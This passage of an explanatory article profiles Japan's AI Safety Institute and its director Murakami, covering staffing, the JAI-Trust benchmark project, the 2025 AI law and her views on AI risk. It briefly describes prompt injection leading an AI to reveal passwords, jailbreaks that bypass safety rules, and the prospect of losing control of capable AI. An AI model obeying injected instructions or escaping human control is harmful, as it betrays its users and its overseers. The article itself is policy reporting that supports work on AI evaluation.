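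In its first years, J-AISI mostly wrote about evaluation and left the evaluations to others. It stated in *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, an early set of slides about its role, that "AISI is not an R&D organization". The field also moved faster than the institute's staff could easily follow. In the March 2026 status report, the institute described its approach as "thinking as we run".

On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for J-AISI to be drastically strengthened and set a goal of 200 people, a size comparable to its British counterpart. She told two of her ministers to gather staff from across government, industry and universities.

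The institute had about 30 people in March 2026. Murakami said in her May slides that it planned to grow to around 60, which would still be less than a third of the prime minister's goal. The secretariat started with five teams, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security. By July 2026 it had three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

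The new aim for J-AISI to evaluate AI itself matters more than the number of groups. In Murakami's summary, the UK and the United States build up evaluation skills inside government and the European Union relies on law and market rules, while Japan wants companies, researchers and officials to create the tests together and the government to be able to run them.

The largest part of this work is JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare systems. Eight groups are working on different risks, including bias, false information, leaks of private data and "jailbreaks", which are tricks that bypass a model's safety rules. Nearly 500 people attended the project's event in May 2026, in person or online.

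Satoshi Sekine (2025), the deputy director who presented the plan, proposed to publish the training data but keep the evaluation data secret inside the testing platform. Otherwise a developer could train a model on the questions, and a high score would mean little. The unpaid volunteers come from many organisations, so keeping the questions secret may be difficult. J-AISI was to pay for the project from fiscal 2026, after a first year on NII's budget.

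Murakami also wants to test more than chatbots. Her March slides include a care robot that pushes a wheelchair through a building. If there is an escalator on the way, the robot has to find another route. If it is accompanying a child instead, it may take the child by the hand and use the escalator. A list of forbidden actions would not be enough to test this, because the right action depends on who is with the robot. The institute plans to simulate many such situations and check how the robot behaves in each.

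J-AISI is still planning the robot tests, but it has begun to measure what some models can do, work it mostly left to others in 2024. By October 2026 it had tested how well AI models develop code for cyberattacks. 日本時事新聞 reported that, on a 16-point scale, GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute judged GLM-5.2's ability on this test to be "limited".

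## Government committees and public positions on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

### The AI System Study Group

In the first half of 2024 Japan had guidelines for companies that develop or use AI, but no AI law. In July the government set up the AI System Study Group (AI制度研究会) to consider whether the country needed one, and Murakami became deputy chair. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both this group and the AI Strategy Council above it. The other twelve members included lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser and employees of Fujitsu, NEC and NTT.

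Prime Minister Kishida attended the first meeting on 2 August and gave the group four principles, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The new system had to balance risk and innovation, adapt quickly as the technology changed, fit international rules, and cover the government's own purchase and use of AI.

Several members were wary of a strict law, but some also doubted that guidelines would be enough. One wanted to keep legal rules to a minimum for now because they could hurt Japan's competitiveness. But when this member had explained Japan's guidelines to foreign companies, the companies changed the subject once they heard there were no penalties. The member therefore also wanted the state to be able to make companies hand over information.

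The minutes name only the ministers and the chair among the speakers, so Murakami's remarks cannot be identified. She attended at least six of the seven meetings: the three joint sessions with the council, and the group's third, fourth and fifth meetings. The Cabinet Office listed her only as director of J-AISI and did not mention Sompo.

On 4 April 2024 Murakami took part in a roundtable that the Japan Economic Foundation (JEF) published as *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* She said the ideal was "not a law, but rather guidelines". A law takes time to come into force, and by then the technology may have moved on, whereas the government can update guidelines with advice from companies and researchers. Because it is wasteful for each company to track the same changes in foreign AI rules, she also wanted companies to share what they learn through the government. At IBM she had been surprised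 by how readily American rivals did this.

### How the group's report became the AI law

After hearing from 15 researchers, companies and others, the group approved a draft report on 26 December 2024. As Matsuo summarised it that day, existing laws would continue to cover products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and a new law would deal with what they missed, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that the group wanted to limit legal rules to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily. Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida as prime minister, told his ministers to prepare a bill.

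A four-week public consultation drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, mostly about false information and regulation. The 38 organisations that replied were more worried about excessive investigations and certification, and about rules that differed from those abroad. The group added examples to the report, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, but officials said the substance had not changed. The group adopted the final version on 4 February 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

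Parliament passed the AI law on 28 May, and the government promulgated it the following week, in June. The law follows the report closely.

| What the study group proposed | What the law contains |
|---|---|
| A stronger centre for AI policy | An AI Strategy Headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister |
| A national strategy | An AI Basic Plan |
| Government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process | Government guidelines in line with international norms |
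| Official investigations and information-gathering, with companies' help | Powers to investigate harmful cases and give guidance and advice; a duty for companies to cooperate |
| Further review as new risks appear | A review clause |

In her slides for a May 2025 talk to researchers, Murakami described Japan's AI law as a soft-law approach set out in hard law, meaning binding legislation that relies on guidelines and similar rules that can't be enforced in court. The law requires the government to write guidelines and companies to cooperate, but it includes no penalties. She contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which has strict penalties, and with deregulation in the United States.

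This is close to what she had wanted in April 2024, because most of the detailed rules are still guidelines. But she may not have influenced the outcome, since Matsuo had also praised Japan's light approach at the roundtable and the business side had supported it in the study group.

Murakami was deputy chair of the group, which also recommended that her own institute, J-AISI, work on ways to make AI safer. The recommendation seems reasonable, since the institute was the obvious place for such work, but it was not independent of her.

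After the law passed, she joined the government's new expert panel on AI strategy, also under Matsuo. She attended its first meeting on 19 September 2025.

### Other public roles

Murakami listed the following roles in her August 2025 slides for Tokyo officials. She gave no starting dates, but she held them all by May, when she showed the same list.

| Area | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Digital policy | Digital Agency, council on the future digital society | Member |
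| Privacy | Personal Information Protection Commission, discussion group on policy | Member |
| Research policy | Education ministry, review of strategic research areas in information science | Member |
| Research policy | National Institute of Informatics | Steering committee member |
| Local government | Tokyo Metropolitan Government, AI strategy expert panel | Member |
| Software talent | IPA, MITOU Advanced programme | Project manager |
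| Business | Keidanren, digital economy committee | Head of the planning subcommittee |
| Business | Institute for International Socio-Economic Studies | Advisory board member |
| Business | World Economic Forum, Network of Global Future Councils | Member |
| Universities | Shiga University (data science) and Rikkyo University (AI) | Advisory board member |
| Academic society | Association for Natural Language Processing | Board member |

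MITOU Advanced supports people who want to turn an original software idea into a product or business, and its project managers select and coach them. Her seat on the board of the Association for Natural Language Processing keeps her in touch with the field she worked in at IBM.

Murakami's most politically significant role is probably her post in a committee of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, which lobbies the government on rules for companies. Miho Naganuma of NEC, who was also in the study group, led a working group in the same committee. If Murakami already had her post in 2024, two of the 14 people who advised on the AI law were senior figures in that committee.

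### Technical and social risks

Murakami divides AI risks into technical and social ones. Technical risks include wrong answers, biased data and weak security. Social risks include invasion of privacy, political misuse, crime, concentration of power and environmental damage. Companies that use AI also face legal and reputational risks.

One of Murakami's technical examples is an Air Canada chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the passenger could have checked the correct terms through a link, but a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay. Another example is prompt injection, in which someone gives an AI system instructions that make it behave in ways its developers did not intend, such as revealing passwords.

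The division between social and technical risk is useful for introducing the subject but does not work well for specific cases. The August slides list a man who used generative AI to create ransomware as an example of social risk. The next slide lists three teenagers who used AI to write a program for breaking into Rakuten Mobile's systems as an example of technical risk, although both cases involve people using AI to write criminal software. The label matters because it suggests who should act. A developer can fix a faulty answer, but dealing with a criminal also takes police and lawmakers.

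Murakami also argues that developers have to judge the safety of the whole system, from its design and data to the application people use, and not only the AI model. For example, developers can reduce bias by cleaning the training data, adjusting the model during training or while it produces an answer, or correcting the answer afterwards. Someone who tests the model alone may miss a problem that a later step adds, or worry about one that a later step removes.

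Developers should therefore consider safety from the first plans, an approach Murakami calls "Safety by Design". She told the Tokyo officials that the right level of safety also depends on who the system is for. A tool that residents use directly needs different protection from one that helps city staff with internal paperwork.

### Anzen and anshin

Japanese has two words that English speakers might translate as "safety". Murakami takes her definition of *anzen*, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. *Anshin* is peace of mind, which is largely subjective. She concludes that technical protection is not enough and that people also need information that lets them use AI without worry.

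Her example is an AI system that decides on insurance payouts or subsidy applications. She says people have a right to know what kind of AI is in use and whether its decisions are correct. Her slides do not explain how an insurer or a city would act on this, but checking what kind of AI is in use is quite different from checking whether its decisions are correct.

If a city trains a system on past subsidy decisions in which officials treated some applicants unfairly, the system may learn to do the same. In her May talk, Murakami mentioned a woman who received a much lower credit limit than her husband, although they had the same income and financial record. The city can test for this by comparing how the system treats similar applicants. But even a fair model will reject the wrong people if another part of the system gives it last year's rules, so the city also has to test the whole process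 with realistic applications. The city must decide early how rejected applicants can appeal, because a system that was not built to record the reasons for its decisions cannot supply them later.

All of this concerns *anzen*. Applicants see none of it, and may distrust a sound decision or accept a bad one. For *anshin*, the city would have to tell applicants that it uses AI, what the AI decides, how often it is wrong and how to get a person to review their case.

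Honest information may not be reassuring. If the city announces that its system wrongly rejects one application in fifty, some applicants will worry more, with good reason. Murakami argues that AI will not spread unless people can feel at ease about its safety. This makes *anshin* partly a means to adoption, and an organisation that mainly wants adoption has a motive to publish only comforting facts. Her claim that people have a right to know is a stronger basis for disclosure, because it applies even when the facts discourage people from using AI.

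The ISO definition also does not specify who decides what is tolerable. An insurer might accept an error rate that its customers would not. Murakami asks how to judge that a system is safe, and J-AISI's evaluation guides answer part of that question, but no guide can determine what is tolerable for everyone.

### "The greatest risk"

Murakami ended her August 2025 talk with the claim that the greatest risk of AI is being too afraid to use it. She had used the slide with this claim in May, June and July.

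Her main reason is that Japan's population is shrinking and employers cannot find enough workers. Japanese workers also produced less per hour in 2023 than workers in any other G7 country, and Japan ranked 23rd in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She thinks Japanese companies became cautious and attached to precedent after the economic bubble burst in the early 1990s, and that companies that avoid AI will become less competitive and less innovative.

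The government makes much the same argument. In a July 2026 Cabinet Office lecture, officials said the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about 15 million, or roughly a fifth, in 30 years. They cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

These figures are good evidence that Japan will lose out if it doesn't use AI. They do not show that failing to use AI is the *greatest* risk, because Murakami did not compare those losses with the harm that AI could do. She may well be right about an insurer or a city office considering an ordinary AI tool, but her claim is much harder to defend for AI in general.

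### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Many AI researchers would put other dangers first. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They fear that people could lose control of very capable systems, or that somebody could use one to make a biological weapon. On this view, a country can later earn back the money it loses by starting slowly with AI, but some AI disasters would be irreversible.

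Murakami acknowledges these risks but says little about them. At the 2024 roundtable she accepted the future risk of a "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, but said that for now AI had more advantages than disadvantages for companies. Her 2025 slides cover "dual use", the potential for the same technology to serve good and bad purposes, and mention military, biological and chemical misuse.

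In May and June 2025 she also showed a slide summarising the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries. It covered attacks with biological weapons, the difficulty of controlling AI systems, developers' incomplete understanding of how their own systems work, and the limits of safety tests. She left the slide out of the August talk, perhaps because city officials have little influence over such risks.

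In the May talk, she told researchers that the worldwide debate was split between the "ultra-practical" and the "ultra-abstract", and that only researchers could close the gap. Her own talks are mostly practical.

The two positions are mostly about different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Whether an insurer uses AI to assess storm damage makes little difference to whether a developer loses control of its most powerful model. A country could encourage insurers to use AI and strictly regulate the developers of the most powerful models. But Murakami's slogan doesn't make this distinction, and she heads the body that would have to warn the government about a dangerous model. She argues that making AI safe will lead cautious companies to use it. That is a good reason to fix a flawed product, but it doesn't much help a safety institute decide when to advise against using or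 releasing one.

### From the 2024 roundtable to 2026

In April 2024, Murakami said that not using AI "may in itself be a risk", that people overestimate risks they do not understand, and that somebody should explain the risks to people who are not engineers. She compared guidelines to guardrails, saying that complete freedom can make companies more afraid and that a clear limit lets them use AI with peace of mind. By 2025 she was calling not using AI "the greatest risk", but her reasoning was the same.

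In 2026 she gave more attention to particular failures, such as the AI agent and care robot scenarios in her March slides. In April she wrote in Women AI Initiative Japan's press release that AI treats women unfairly in recruitment because the teams that develop it lack diversity. She said more women should therefore take part in developing and using it. She also expected AI to help women balance work with the rest of their lives.

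Her explanation of the bias is only partly convincing. Her own 2025 slides cite Amazon's recruitment system, which was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". A more diverse team might have noticed this sooner, but the data would have been the same. Amazon's developers found the problem and tried to correct it, but the company abandoned the system because it could not rule out other discrimination.

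The government's priorities shifted more visibly. It adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision in June 2026, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft put more weight on cyberattacks that exploit AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and on cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. It also included support for technology that detects AI-generated content. AI adoption remained a priority, and in the July lecture officials called for an "AI transformation" of all of society.

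All of Murakami's known statements from 2026 predate the draft, so it is unclear whether her emphasis changed in response. She had already discussed AI-aided cybercrime in talks a year earlier, including the ransomware and Rakuten Mobile cases. The institute's later cyberattack tests reflect its duties at least as much as her own opinion.

The November 2026 proposal for safety duties and penalties goes well beyond the guidelines Murakami preferred in 2024. Her May 2026 slides suggest she was at least prepared for binding law, but she has made no known public comment on whether she now thinks Japan needs it.
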